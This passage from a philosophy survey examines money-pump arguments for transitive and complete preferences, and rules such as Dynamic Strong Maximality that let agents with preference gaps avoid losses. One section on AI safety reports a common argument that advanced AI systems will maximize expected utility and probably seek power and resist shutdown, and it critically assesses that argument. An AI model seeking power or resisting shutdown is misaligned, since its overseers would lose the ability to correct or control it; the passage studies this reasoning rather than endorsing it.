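Someone accused of intransitive indifferences can therefore reply that these are really gaps in their preferences. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that whether this reply works depends on how one interprets hard choices, such as the choice between careers as a clarinettist and as a lawyer. It seems reasonable to judge neither career at least as preferable as the other. The person's preferences may be incomplete, or they may be complete but indeterminate, so that the person either prefers one career or is indifferent,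 but it is indeterminate which. Gustafsson concludes that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences, but works if rationality requires completeness and permits indeterminacy.

In the running example, if the agent's preferences are incomplete, none of the three relations holds between A and B. If they are instead indeterminate, each value of k from 5 to 15 gives a candidate for the agent's true ranking, and B has a definite place in every candidate. An agent whose preferences were intransitive under every candidate would have complete, intransitive preferences whichever candidate was correct, so the pump would work on them. They couldn't escape by saying that a comparison is missing, because every candidate compares all the options.

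This is why *Money-Pump Arguments* defends completeness before transitivity. Some violations of transitivity involve a gap, as when the teacher ranks Ann above Bob and Bob equal to Carol but leaves Ann and Carol unranked. The money pumps for cyclic preferences can't show that her preferences are irrational. Gustafsson rules out such cases by arguing that rationality forbids gaps, which leaves only complete preferences to deal with. His argument for completeness doesn't rely on transitivity, so his reasoning isn't circular. But anyone who rejects the argument for completeness can also reject this argument for full transitivity.

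Gustafsson can defend Suzumura consistency without assuming completeness. In any cycle that it forbids, each option is at least as preferable as the next, so the dominance principle applies to a set of lotteries like those above, with one event for each option. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore has as much reason to avoid these cycles as an agent with complete preferences.

Gaps may not excuse intransitive strict preferences either. Suppose you prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. If you are indifferent between A and C, *Money-Pump Arguments* can exploit you with a fourth offer. The same four offers seem to work when there is a gap between A and C, provided that you also avoid choices that could leave you with a soured version of something you could have had. The compromise view about the two boxes provides an example, with the first box and $2 as A, the second box and $1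 as B, and the second box and the lottery ticket as C. Suppose you hold the first box with $2, and accepting any of these offers ends the series:

| Offer | The trader offers |
|---|---|
| 1 | first box with $1.99 |
| 2 | second box with $1 |
| 3 | second box with the ticket and one cent |
| 4 | second box with the ticket |

At the fourth offer, you might take the ticket or keep what you have. At the third, you would take the ticket and the cent, to avoid ending up with the ticket alone. You prefer the second box with $1 to the ticket and the cent, so you would take the box and the $1 at the second offer. You prefer the first box with $1.99 to the second box with $1, so you accept the first offer and lose a cent without gaining anything. Whether rationality requires the precaution at the third offer is a central question in the argument for completeness.

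### Whether exploitation shows irrationality

One objection is that even if the pump works, it shows only that certain preferences would lead to losses in strange circumstances. Few people meet a trader like this, and anyone who does can walk away. Gustafsson answers that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on whom you happen to meet. He doesn't claim that cyclic preferences usually do harm, so the possibility that they sometimes do good is no objection to his argument.

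Rabinowicz accepts that agents with cyclic preferences can be exploited but doubts that this proves them irrational. In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), he takes such arguments to show only that a disunified agent, which makes each choice separately, had better satisfy the constraints if it wants to avoid exploitation. This gives the agent a practical reason to have transitive preferences but doesn't show that rationality requires them. The practical reason may be enough for someone designing an agent that will trade with strangers.

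Others think the exploitation is only a symptom of a deeper fault. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes David Lewis making this point about beliefs. Lewis says that someone whose beliefs expose them to a set of losing bets has contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational whether or not anyone offers the bets.

In 2013, Gustafsson tried to show the fault in cyclic preferences directly, without a trader or a series of choices. Suppose you have to choose once from {A, B, C}, and you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Whatever you choose, you could have had something you prefer. Planning ahead or refusing to trade can't help, because there is only one choice.

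Levy objects that the cycle consists of preferences between pairs, which needn't determine what you prefer when all three options are available. Maurice can happily choose Rome from the full set, because nobody would think visiting Rome was cowardly. Even if rationality requires you to treat choosing C over A and choosing C over B as the same, you may regard choosing C from all three differently. You could also pick at random. Levy concludes only that this version of the argument does no better than the original, not that cyclic preferences are rational.

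His objection is convincing if a preference is only about what to choose from a pair. It is weaker if a preference is a judgement that one outcome is better than another, and if adding a third outcome changes nothing you care about. You then still judge C to be better than A when you choose A from all three, and picking at random doesn't change that.

Preferential gaps don't cause this problem on either view of preference. If the agent in the running example chooses A+ or B from {A, A+, B}, it prefers nothing on the menu to what it chose.

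## The money-pump argument for completeness

An agent can follow every preference it has and still lose money through the choices its preferences leave open. To argue for completeness from this, one must show either that being vulnerable to such a loss is itself irrational, or that some series of offers forces the agent to take the loss.

### Two small trees

In the single-souring pump, the agent holds A and may swap it for B. If it does, it may then swap B for A−. The single-sweetening pump is the same except that the second offer is A+. Suppose the agent applies maximality to each choice separately.

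| Pump | First choice | Second choice | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | A or B | B or A− | A, B or A− |
| Single-sweetening | A or B | B or A+ | A, B or A+ |

There is a gap between the two options at every choice, so maximality permits either one. It therefore permits a loss in the first pump (ending up with A−) and a missed gain in the second (keeping A), but requires neither. The agent avoids the loss if it refuses either swap. It avoids the missed gain if it makes the first swap, since it then ends up with B or A+ and has no preference between them. An agent that tossed a fair coin at every gap would suffer the loss a quarter of the time and miss the gain half the time.

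Planning ahead solves the second problem more easily than the first. If the agent applies maximality to the final results at the start, it rules out keeping A in the sweetening pump, because it could get A+ instead. It must therefore swap A for B, and no later choice can leave it with a missed gain. The same method doesn't prevent the loss in the souring pump, because the agent, like the naive agent described earlier, may change its plan once it holds B.

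### Ten cents a round

In the cycle that Bales and colleagues describe, the agent repeats the same permissive choices, going from A to B to B+ and back to A, and loses ten cents each round. After 100 rounds it has made 300 trades and holds A again, but is $10 poorer. Its preferences required the 100 trades it paid for but only permitted the other 200.

Suppose ten cents is worth 0.1 units of utility in the running example. After 100 rounds, the value of the agent's holding has fallen from 10 to 0 under every completion. B is worth at least 5 under every completion, so the agent would now prefer either original prize to what it holds.

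A trader can't count on this, because an agent with no preference between two things may refuse to swap them. An agent that tosses a coin at each gap will almost certainly refuse at least one of the 200 swaps. But if the trader can repeat refused offers, refusals only slow him down. Each swap across a gap then takes two offers on average, so 100 rounds take about 500 offers. A rule that merely permits a loss can therefore be nearly as bad for an agent's designer as one that requires it.

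Bales and colleagues set the problem aside. They note that many theories have trouble with series of choices, and that the remedies proposed elsewhere, such as committing to a plan or taking past decisions into account, might also work for agents with incomplete preferences.

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

To make the loss compulsory, *Money-Pump Arguments* starts from the precaution mentioned earlier, of keeping A in the single-souring pump to avoid the risk of ending up with A−. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this. The general principle, which he calls precautionary backward induction, is:

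*Don't choose X over Y if some possible result of X is worse than some possible result of Y, and no possible result of Y is worse than any possible result of X.*

The possible results are those the agent could reach through later choices that aren't irrational. This principle also works in the single-sweetening pump. A+ is better than A, and B isn't worse than A, so the agent must swap A for B. A cautious agent therefore avoids both the loss and the missed gain.

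Caution doesn't help if every first step is risky. In the Dual-Souring Money Pump, the agent first chooses between two branches. One leads to a choice between A− and B, and the other to a choice between B− and A. Either way, the agent may end up with a soured version of a prize it could have had. But it may instead end up with A or B unsoured, so a trader has little reason to offer these choices.

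The Precaution Money Pump guarantees the trader a profit. The agent starts with A, and the trader makes it a series of offers, which ends as soon as the agent accepts one. A−− is a soured version of A−. The agent has a preferential gap between B and each of A, A− and A−−, and also between A and B−.

| Offer | The agent holds | The trader offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A− |
| 2 | A | A−− |
| 3 | A | B |
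| 4 | A | B− |

Working backwards:

1. At the fourth offer, the agent may keep A or take B−, since it has no preference between them.
2. At the third offer, it can have B now. Refusing could leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and couldn't get it anything it prefers to B. Precaution requires it to take B.
3. At the second offer, it can have A−− now or B later. It has no preference between these, so it may do either.
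4. At the first offer, it can have A− now. Refusing could leave it with A−−, which is worse, or with B, which it doesn't prefer. Precaution requires it to take A−.

So the agent pays at the first offer, although it could have kept A by refusing all four. Nobody prefers A−− to A, so the second offer matters only because the agent expects to give up A for B at the third offer anyway. If small differences in money never resolve the gaps in the agent's preferences, Gustafsson can add more rounds at the start, so that the agent begins by paying a large sum to make the trader leave.

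### The case for precaution

Gustafsson doesn't simply assume that an agent should be cautious. He derives a minimal version of the principle, which is enough for his pump, from the single-souring pump:

1. Swapping A for B and then B for A− is an irrational sequence of choices, because the agent knew that it could keep A.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
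3. The second swap isn't irrational. By Decision-Tree Separability, only the options the agent can still reach matter, and it doesn't prefer B to A−. So the first swap must be irrational.
4. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent actually does later. So the first swap is irrational even if the agent would then have kept B.

The pump also requires that each option can be soured without closing the gap. Gustafsson's definition of a gap guarantees this for only one of the two options. He argues that whatever makes two options hard to compare should affect them symmetrically, and the running example satisfies this condition.

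Włodek Rabinowicz has challenged the second step. Suppose an agent is undecided between a ranking with B above both A and A−, and one with B below both. The first ranking supports swapping A for B, and the second supports swapping B for A−. Each swap may then be acceptable even though the sequence isn't, since A is above A− in both rankings. Gustafsson replies that a requirement on the sequence alone couldn't guide the agent, because it wouldn't change what the agent should do at any moment.

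The fourth step reverses Gustafsson's 2016 view that the first swap is irrational if the agent goes on to take A−, but permissible if it keeps B. He now objects that this view would make the rationality of a choice depend on future events.

These steps imply that the agent has no rational first choice in the Dual-Souring Money Pump, if it is also irrational there to end up with a soured version of a prize one could have had. By separability, the second choice isn't irrational, so the first must be, and this is true whichever branch the agent chooses. Gustafsson could take this as further evidence that gaps are irrational, but someone who finds gaps reasonable could equally take it as evidence that one of the steps is false.

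### Why not just choose well later?

The obvious objection is that the agent can refuse all four offers. It never prefers the trader's offer over A, so refusing never goes against its preferences. It pays only to protect itself from its own later choices. If it always keeps what it has when it lacks a preference, and knows this about itself, then it knows that it would keep A at the fourth offer and has no reason to avoid reaching that offer.

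Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain to follow such a tie-breaking rule. He answers that this certainty makes no difference, because his derivation includes no assumption about what the agent expects to do. A critic might add that the agent would be irrational to break its own rule. This claim would block the derivation at the third step, but it contradicts Decision-Tree Separability. Once the agent holds B in the single-souring pump, Gustafsson regards its earlier decision to give up A as a sunk cost. He gives the same answer to the suggestion that the agent should assume its first swap was rational and so keep B to follow through on it.

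But precaution seems too strong even for an agent that can't control its later choices. Let q be the probability that it would take B− at the fourth offer. In the running example, B is worth k and B− is worth k − 1, so when k is 5, refusing the third offer has an expected utility of

10(1 − q) + 4q = 10 − 6q.

This is at least 5, the value of B, unless q exceeds 5/6. Prospectism therefore permits the agent to refuse B and risk ending up with B−, whereas Precaution forbids it even if q is one in a million. Under Precaution, a tiny risk of getting a slightly worse version of B would settle the choice between A and B, even though a certain bonus of several units does not.

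The same is true at the first offer. Even if the agent were sure to take B at the third offer, prospectism would permit it to refuse A− unless it had more than a 6/7 chance of taking A−− at the second. Precaution is much more plausible for an agent that is indifferent between A and B, because then even a small risk of B− makes refusing B the worse option. Precaution may seem obvious partly because it is easy to mistake a preferential gap for indifference.

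Gustafsson's derivation doesn't weigh risks, so he could accept these numbers and still insist on the principle. But then the first two steps look less secure, because an agent that takes a small risk of choosing badly later, and is unlucky, may not have chosen irrationally at any point. The forcing pump works against an agent that accepts all of Gustafsson's premises, but someone who thinks gaps are rational has good reason not to accept them all.

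### What follows from avoiding losses

The argument for completeness matters in AI safety because of some common reasoning about advanced AI systems. According to this reasoning, certain "coherence theorems" show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Those who reason this way then infer that sufficiently advanced systems will behave like expected utility maximizers, because such systems won't pursue dominated strategies. Many writers add that these systems will probably seek power and resist being shut down.

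Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem says this. He goes through the ones that people usually cite:

| Theorem | What it says | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | An agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility | Says nothing about dominated strategies |
| Dutch book results | An agent whose beliefs violate the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Constrains beliefs but not preferences |
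| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Says nothing about preferences or dominated strategies |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some suitable probabilities | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes completeness. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper in which Steve Omohundro overlooked completeness.

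Money-pump arguments connect preferences with dominated strategies, but they depend on assumptions that might be false. Thornley rejects the assumption that an agent with preferential gaps won't let its past choices limit its later ones. The agent could refuse to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. In the Precaution Money Pump, an agent with this policy can turn down A−, but then it won't take A−−. If it turns down B, it won't take B−. It ends up with A or B and pays nothing.

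One reader objected that by this standard there are no impossibility theorems about voting either, since one can always question the assumptions of Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting method satisfies a certain set of reasonable-looking conditions. Thornley replied that he was using earlier writers' definition of a coherence theorem. He seems to be right on that definition. Coherence theorems were supposed to show that agents need complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies, and a theorem that assumes complete preferences can't show this.

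Thornley's argument also separates Gustafsson's claim that rationality requires completeness from the prediction that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. Even if Gustafsson is right that past choices shouldn't affect what it is rational to do now, a system whose past choices affect its current ones will still keep its money. The risk of losses therefore gives its designers little reason to remove the gaps in its preferences, and creates little pressure for training to remove them.

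It doesn't follow that advanced systems will have incomplete preferences, or that they will never lose money through them. An agent loses nothing through a gap in its preferences until someone who knows about the gap and has the right goods to trade tries to exploit it. Complete preferences wouldn't protect the agent against lies, threats or better-informed traders. Ranking every pair of options consistently also takes effort that might be more useful elsewhere. Majority voting can produce cyclic preferences, yet companies whose boards vote this way survive in competitive markets. Pressure to avoid losses might make a system act more like an expected utility maximizer in the situations it meets most often, without making it one in every situation.

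### Peterson's weak money pump

Prospectism permits an option only if that option comes top under some completion. *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument* (Peterson 2015) shows that this rule, which might seem safer than maximality, still permits a series of choices that the agent knows will lead to a sure loss. *Ensemble prospectism* (Kaivanto 2017) sets out the three trades, which involve no uncertainty about the prizes. The last column applies them to the running example.

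| Step | Trade | Completions that support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+ for B | k is 11 or more |
| 2 | B for A | k is 10 or less |
| 3 | A and a small payment for A+ | all |

The agent ends up with A+ again, minus the payment. No single completion supports both of the first two trades. But prospectism permits a choice if at least one completion supports it, and that completion can differ from one choice to the next.

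The same thing can happen with gambles. In the earlier example with a die, the sweetened box has a one-in-six chance of containing A and otherwise contains B, and the plain box contains the other prize. Suppose the agent starts with the sweetened box. Under prospectism, it may swap that box for the plain one if k is 8.5 or less under some completion. It may then swap the plain box for the sweetened box without its dollar if k is 10 or more under some completion. It will then pay, say, 50 cents to get the dollar back. With a fair coin instead of the die, the pump fails at the first trade, because prospectism requires the agent to keep the sweetened box. Deferentialism permits the first two trades even with a fair coin, so it is open to this pump in more cases than prospectism is.

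Peterson argues that we should reject any theory that permits a series of choices like this, and suggests that it may be a mistake to look for decision rules for agents with incomplete preferences at all. This goes too far, because prospectism permits the loss only when the agent applies the rule afresh after each trade. If the agent applies it once, to the final results of all the available plans, it forbids ending up with A+ minus a payment, since keeping A+ is better under every completion. The possible loss is therefore a reason to control how an agent uses its rule over time, whether that rule is prospectism, maximality or deferentialism.

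Peterson mentions Nicolas Espinoza's answer that rationality requires a bias towards the status quo, so one should swap only for an option that is equal or better. This stops the pump at the first trade. But an agent with this bias that judges each swap separately will also keep A in the single-sweetening pump and miss A+.

### Ensemble prospectism

Kaivanto tries to save prospectism by letting all the completions vote. If the agent prefers A+ to A and has no other preferences among A+, A and B, there are three possible strict rankings. Kaivanto illustrates the idea with the Borda rule, which gives an option two points for coming first in a ranking, one for coming second and none for coming last:

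| Option | Points if B is ranked top | Points if B is ranked second | Points if B is ranked last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Ensemble prospectism permits only the option that wins the vote. The agent therefore keeps A+ when the trader offers B, and Peterson's pump never starts. Other voting rules would also work, as long as the agent uses the same one throughout the series and neither the rule nor its way of breaking ties is random.

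The same method handles both small trees. When the list is A, B and A−, A comes first and the agent keeps it. When the list is A, B and A+, the agent swaps A for B and then B for A+.

The Borda rule protects the agent only if it votes once on a list of everything that might come up. With A+, A and B on the list, B beats A by three points to one. With B+, B and A− on the list, B+ scores five, A− three and B one, so A− beats B. An agent that drew up a new list for each offer could therefore swap A for B and then B for A−, while always using the Borda rule. Kaivanto's definition takes the list of options as given, but his conditions for avoiding the pump don't require the list to stay the same throughout the series of offers.

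Kaivanto also claims that the method gives the agent a better than even chance of choosing the option that turns out to have the higher utility. He bases this on a puzzle in which someone writes different numbers on two slips of paper. You see one at random and must guess whether it is the larger. You can do better than chance by picking a random threshold and guessing that your number is the larger if it is above the threshold. If the threshold falls between the two numbers, you are always right, and otherwise you are right half the time. Kaivanto treats A as the threshold. Since A+ is always above A, he concludes that A+ is more likely than not to be better than B.

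This doesn't follow from the gaps alone. If k is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 15, A+ is better than B 60% of the time. But if the range were 9 to 29, the agent's gaps and Borda scores would be the same, and B would be better than A+ 90% of the time. The claim also assumes that B has a utility that the agent hasn't discovered yet. That may be true of someone who will learn what they want, but an agent that simply has no preference between A+ and B has no hidden utility to discover.

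With a fixed list and a fixed voting rule, ensemble prospectism escapes Peterson's pump by replacing the agent's preferences with a complete ranking, in which A+ is better than B and B is better than A. The agent's choices then no longer reflect the gaps that prospectism was meant to accommodate. An agent could get the same protection without voting by setting k to 7 once and never changing it.

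## Rules that use past choices and plans to avoid losses

The rules in this section are meant to protect an agent from money pumps without filling the gaps in its preferences. When choosing between two options, the agent also considers others, such as those it turned down earlier or could get later.

### Keeping what one has

Gerasimou's agent that keeps what it has unless it strictly prefers something else is already safe from money pumps. Gerasimou credits the proof to Michael Mandler. But the agent's choices may look irrational. It refuses B if it starts with A, refuses A+ if it starts with B, and accepts A+ if it starts with A. An observer who treated each choice as a strict preference would conclude that the agent ranks A above B, B above A+, and A+ above A. Mandler (2005) argues in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* that choices can be intransitive and still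 rational when preferences are incomplete. Here the agent loses nothing from the apparent cycle, because each refusal leaves it with what it already had.

In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield responds to Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, who claim that "better than" is intransitive. Handfield proposes instead that some of the options are incommensurate, and that a rational agent facing them may reasonably stick with the status quo.

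Mu (2021), in *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, studies an agent that goes through a list of options in order, compares each with its current choice, and keeps its current choice when it can't compare the two. Mu characterizes the patterns of choice that this procedure can produce, and the preferences that could explain a given pattern. With the preferences from the running example, the result depends on the order of the list:

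| Order of the list | Final choice |
|---|---|
| A, B, A+ | A+ |
| A+, B, A | A+ |
| B, A, A+ | B |

The agent never ends up with A, whatever the order. More generally, if its preferences are transitive, it never ends up with an option when it prefers another on the list. Suppose it finished with X but preferred Y. If Y came after X, the agent would have switched to Y. If Y came before X, the agent either took Y or kept an option because it didn't prefer Y to it. It only switched later to options it preferred to the one it held, so by transitivity it can't have finished with an option to which it prefers Y.

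An agent that swaps only for something it prefers can switch from A to A+ on Mu's list, because it can compare the two directly. The same habit fails in the single-sweetening pump, where the agent holds A and can get A+ only by first accepting B. It doesn't prefer B to A, so it never gets A+.

### Remembering what one turned down

An agent can safely accept swaps across a gap if it remembers what it gave up. Thornley's policy, which blocked the Precaution Money Pump, amounts to this rule:

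*Don't settle on an option if you strictly prefer something that you have already turned down.*

In the single-souring pump, the agent may still swap A for B. If it does, it has turned down A, so it then refuses A−. It ends up with either A or B, and neither is a loss.

The rule also stops the ten-cent cycle in the first round. The agent swaps A for B and pays ten cents for B+, but it won't then swap B+ for A, since it would be back where it started with ten cents less. The rule also blocks the second of Martin Peterson's three trades, because that trade would give the agent A, which is worse than the A+ it gave up in the first.

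The rule requires no foresight, so it works even when the trader makes up his offers as he goes along. If the agent can always keep what it holds and its preferences are transitive, the rule always allows at least one option, because what the agent holds is never worse than anything it has turned down.

The rule can forbid every available option if the agent can lose what it holds. Suppose the agent swaps A for B, a thief takes B, and it must now choose between A− and nothing. It likes both less than A, which it turned down, so the rule as stated forbids both. A designer would have to add an exception for such cases, perhaps by having the agent ignore a rejected option once an accident has made the comparison pointless.

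In the single-sweetening pump, remembering past choices isn't enough to ensure that the agent gets A+. At the first offer, the agent has no preference between A and B and hasn't turned anything down, so it may keep A, in which case it is never offered A+. To rule this out, the agent has to know that the offer of A+ will come and take it into account before choosing.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

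Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, combines memory and planning in a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, or DSM. It builds on Richard Bradley's strong maximality, which removes options that the agent likes less than another and then any that it ranks equal to those. DSM applies this to plans:

*DSM permits a plan at a given point if and only if (a) strong maximality permits it among the plans still available, and (b) the agent did not strictly prefer another plan that was available earlier.*

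At each choice, the agent lists the plans it can still carry out and keeps those that strong maximality permits. It then discards any plan it liked less than another it could have followed earlier, even if that other plan is no longer possible. It takes the first step of one of the remaining plans.

In the souring pump, the available plans lead to A, B or A−. The agent prefers A to A−, so it may only plan to end up with A or B. If it swaps A for B, it can still plan to keep B or take A−. Condition (a) allows both, because the agent has a gap between B and A−. But condition (b) forbids A−, because the agent could have kept A, which it prefers to A−.

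In the sweetening pump, the possible plans end in A, B or A+. The agent prefers A+ to A, so condition (a) forbids keeping A, and the agent must make the first swap. It may then keep B or swap B for A+.

| Rule | Possible results in the souring pump | Possible results in the sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality, one choice at a time | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Swap only for something preferred | A | A |
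| Thornley's memory rule, without planning | A or B | A, B or A+ |
| DSM | A or B | B or A+ |

DSM permits exactly the final outcomes that maximality would permit if the agent could choose directly among them all. This is also true in the Dual-Souring Money Pump, where the agent has no rational first step by Gustafsson's reasoning. Under DSM, the agent may take either branch, as long as it then takes the unsoured prize.

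### What the agent needs to assume

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if nobody can force it into a loss and it never accepts a loss or misses a gain, even when its preferences permit it to. The main results all assume that preferences are Suzumura consistent, but don't require full transitivity.

| How the agent chooses | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myopically, with strong maximality | Outcomes are certain | No forced loss |
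| Naively, with DSM | Outcomes are certain, or chances don't depend on later plans | No loss or missed gain |
| By backward induction, with DSM | Outcomes are certain or uncertain | No loss or missed gain |

The first result holds because a trader could force a myopic agent from A to A− only by offering it, at every step, something it prefers to what it has. Those preferences would form a chain from A up to A−. Since the agent also prefers A to A−, the chain would close into a cycle that Suzumura consistency forbids.

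Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, which is supposed to force a loss on agents with gaps, does not force one on the myopic agent, because that agent never takes the precaution that makes the pump work. It refuses A− at the first offer because it prefers A, and refuses A−− for the same reason. It may still end up with B− through its own later choices. An agent that follows DSM can avoid that as well, because it may plan only for A or B out of the five possible results (A, A−, A−−, B and B−).

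In the earlier examples, the naive agent ended up with A− because it kept reconsidering its plans. Condition (b) prevents this. Petersen proves that when outcomes are certain, any plan the agent accepts now will remain acceptable as the agent carries it out, and any continuation it accepts later is one it would have accepted earlier.

When outcomes are uncertain, Petersen adds three assumptions. For each function in its set, the agent values a plan by taking the probability-weighted average of the value of what it would do in each case. Its preferences don't change as it moves through the tree. The probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

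The last assumption fails in some versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that you will leave the thousand when you see the million. Your chance of seeing the million then depends on what you plan to do once you see it. Naive agents with complete preferences have trouble with such cases too, so Petersen doesn't treat the restriction as an objection to gaps.

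Avoiding a loss under uncertainty means not following a plan when another has a higher expected utility under every completion. This can require more than looking at the choice in hand. Suppose the agent in the running example will see a fair coin land and then choose between A+ and B on heads, or between B+ and A on tails. It has four plans:

| On heads | On tails | Expected utility when k = 5 | when k = 10 | when k = 15 |
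|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | B+ | 8.5 | 11 | 13.5 |
| B | B+ | 5.5 | 10.5 | 15.5 |
| A+ | A | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| B | A | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |

These are the two boxes from Hare's puzzle, except that the agent sees the coin before choosing. Taking B on heads and A on tails means taking the plain box either way. Under every completion, this plan is worse by 1 than always taking the other box, which contains A+ or B+. The remaining three plans are acceptable at the start.

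Now suppose the agent doesn't settle on a plan until the coin has landed. It could take B on heads as part of the second plan, and A on tails as part of the third. Each choice belongs to an acceptable plan, but an agent disposed to choose this way is carrying out the fourth plan, which it had reason to reject. To avoid this, it has to decide before the toss what it would do on heads and on tails, and remember both decisions. Remembering the options it has turned down isn't enough, because the agent never ends up with anything worse than an option it had in that branch, and the loss appears only when the results are averaged over heads and tails, or after many tosses.

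DSM also requires less of an agent that is unsure what offers will come. Suppose it holds A, can swap it for B, and thinks it will then be able to swap B for A+ with probability p. If it plans to take A+ whenever it can, swapping A for B has an expected utility of (1 − p)k + 11p. When k is 5, this exceeds the utility of keeping A, which is 10, only if p is more than 5/6. Below that, DSM permits the agent to keep A, although it might later learn that it could have had A+.

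An agent that doesn't know the second offer is coming may also keep A and regret it. Petersen points out that an agent indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake, so the mistake comes from the agent's lack of information.

### Why backward induction needs more than strong maximality

If a gap in its preferences makes a later choice unpredictable, an agent following Gustafsson's precaution treats that choice as a risk. Petersen instead uses a procedure from Rabinowicz that splits the problem into cases.

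In the souring pump, the agent first supposes that it would keep B at the second offer and compares A with B, which leaves A or B as the result. It then supposes that it would take A− and compares A with A−, which leaves only A. Finally, it compares these two results. It may therefore swap A for B on the supposition that it will keep B. At the second offer, it follows that plan unless it has a positive reason not to, and a gap gives it no such reason. Gustafsson and Petersen thus disagree about whether the agent may treat its later choice as one it can settle now.

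Petersen shows that this procedure can still go wrong if the agent uses plain strong maximality, because strong maximality violates a condition called Set Expansion. If a rule permits two options from a menu, and still permits one of them when the menu grows, Set Expansion requires it to still permit the other.

This can matter for the teacher with one prize to award, who prefers Ann to Bob, ranks Bob equal to Carol, and leaves Ann and Carol unranked. Suppose she can give the prize to Carol today, or wait until tomorrow and choose between Ann and Bob. Tomorrow she would choose Ann, so backward induction leaves her with a choice between Carol today and Ann tomorrow. Strong maximality permits either, but if she considers all three pupils together, it permits only Ann, as before.

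By the time she considers Carol, backward induction has dropped Bob from the comparison. If she strictly preferred Bob to Carol, and still didn't rank Ann against Carol, giving Carol the prize would be a missed gain. With DSM, she compares Carol with every plan available today, including choosing Bob tomorrow. Backward induction wouldn't cause this problem for an agent with transitive preferences and certain outcomes, because whenever the agent dropped a plan, it would keep one at least as good.

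Using DSM for backward induction also removes the restriction on probabilities, so the agent can handle the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Petersen still assumes that the agent averages over the possible cases and that its preferences stay the same.

### Resolute choice

Petersen regards resolute choice as the easiest way to make an agent with incomplete preferences invulnerable to money pumps, since the agent never departs from a plan it found acceptable at the start. DSM is less rigid. In the sweetening pump, a resolute agent that planned to get A+ would go on to get it, but an agent that follows DSM may change its mind and keep B, because B was also acceptable at the start.

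Resolute choice also has a practical drawback. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, points out that without separability, an agent can't use dynamic programming, which solves each later part of a problem on its own and uses those solutions to solve the earlier parts. Dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle that every part of the best plan is itself the best plan for the situation it starts from. If the right choice depends on what was possible earlier, the agent can't solve the parts separately.

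For example, suppose an agent faces four rounds, each with a coin toss followed by a choice between two options. Counting every possible history, there are 170 points at which it might have to choose, and dynamic programming handles each of them once. An agent that listed complete plans would have to compare 2³⁰ of them, or more than a billion.

Jaffray treats resolute choice as cooperation between the successive selves of one decision maker, and proposes versions that remain practical to compute. They are meant to prevent money pumps and other dominated strategies, and to keep the agent from paying to avoid information. The work covers departures from expected utility in general, not incomplete preferences specifically. But an agent that follows DSM by listing all its plans would have the same computational problem that these versions are meant to avoid.

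### The holiday puzzle

Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, defends a way of using past choices that is supposed to demand less than resoluteness. He starts from a puzzle by Brian Hedden in which you can't rank a safari holiday against a scuba diving holiday, even if one of them comes with $50. On Monday, you put $50 in either the box with the safari tickets or the box with the scuba tickets. On Tuesday, you take one box home.

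| Monday | Tuesday | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money with the safari | Take the safari | Safari and $50 |
| Money with the safari | Take the scuba | Scuba |
| Money with the scuba | Take the safari | Safari |
| Money with the scuba | Take the scuba | Scuba and $50 |

It seems fine to put the money in either box. But if you put it with the safari and then take the scuba, you have given up $50 you could have had with the scuba. This has the same structure as the Dual-Souring Money Pump, with the missing $50 as the souring.

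Three plausible claims conflict in this puzzle. The first is that preferences can be incomplete. The second is that you may choose an option if you don't prefer any other available option to it. The third is that you may not take the box without the money on Tuesday. But on Tuesday you don't prefer the safari with $50 to the scuba without it, so the first two claims imply that you may take the box without the money.

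Hedden seems to give up the third claim, Adam Elga gives up the first, and Seamus Bradley gives up the second. Bradley keeps the weaker principle that you may never choose an option if you prefer another, and that you may always choose an option that you weakly prefer to every alternative. If you prefer no alternative to an option but don't weakly prefer it to all of them, your preferences don't determine whether you may choose it.

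When an agent's preferences don't settle a choice, something else has to, and Seamus Bradley calls it picking. Philosophers usually say that a person choosing between identical cans of soup picks one without any reason to choose it over the others. Bradley thinks that when options are incomparable, some ways of picking are more rational than others, and that a rational agent picks so that its choices are consistent over time.

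Putting the money with the safari on Monday therefore commits you to picking the safari on Tuesday, even if you hadn't made a plan. Similarly, you can be committed to the consequences of something you assert without having worked them out. This offers an answer to Martin Peterson's objection that planning can't help someone who didn't know on Monday that Tuesday's choice was coming. Thornley's rule can also handle this case if the agent remembers on Tuesday that it could have put the money in the other box.

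Seamus Bradley argues that you should honour the commitment on Tuesday because you have to pick one box somehow, and a policy of following through means you never turn down free money. He compares it to exercising regularly, where the habit matters even though no particular Tuesday matters much. Unlike a resolute person with cyclic preferences, you don't prefer to break the commitment.

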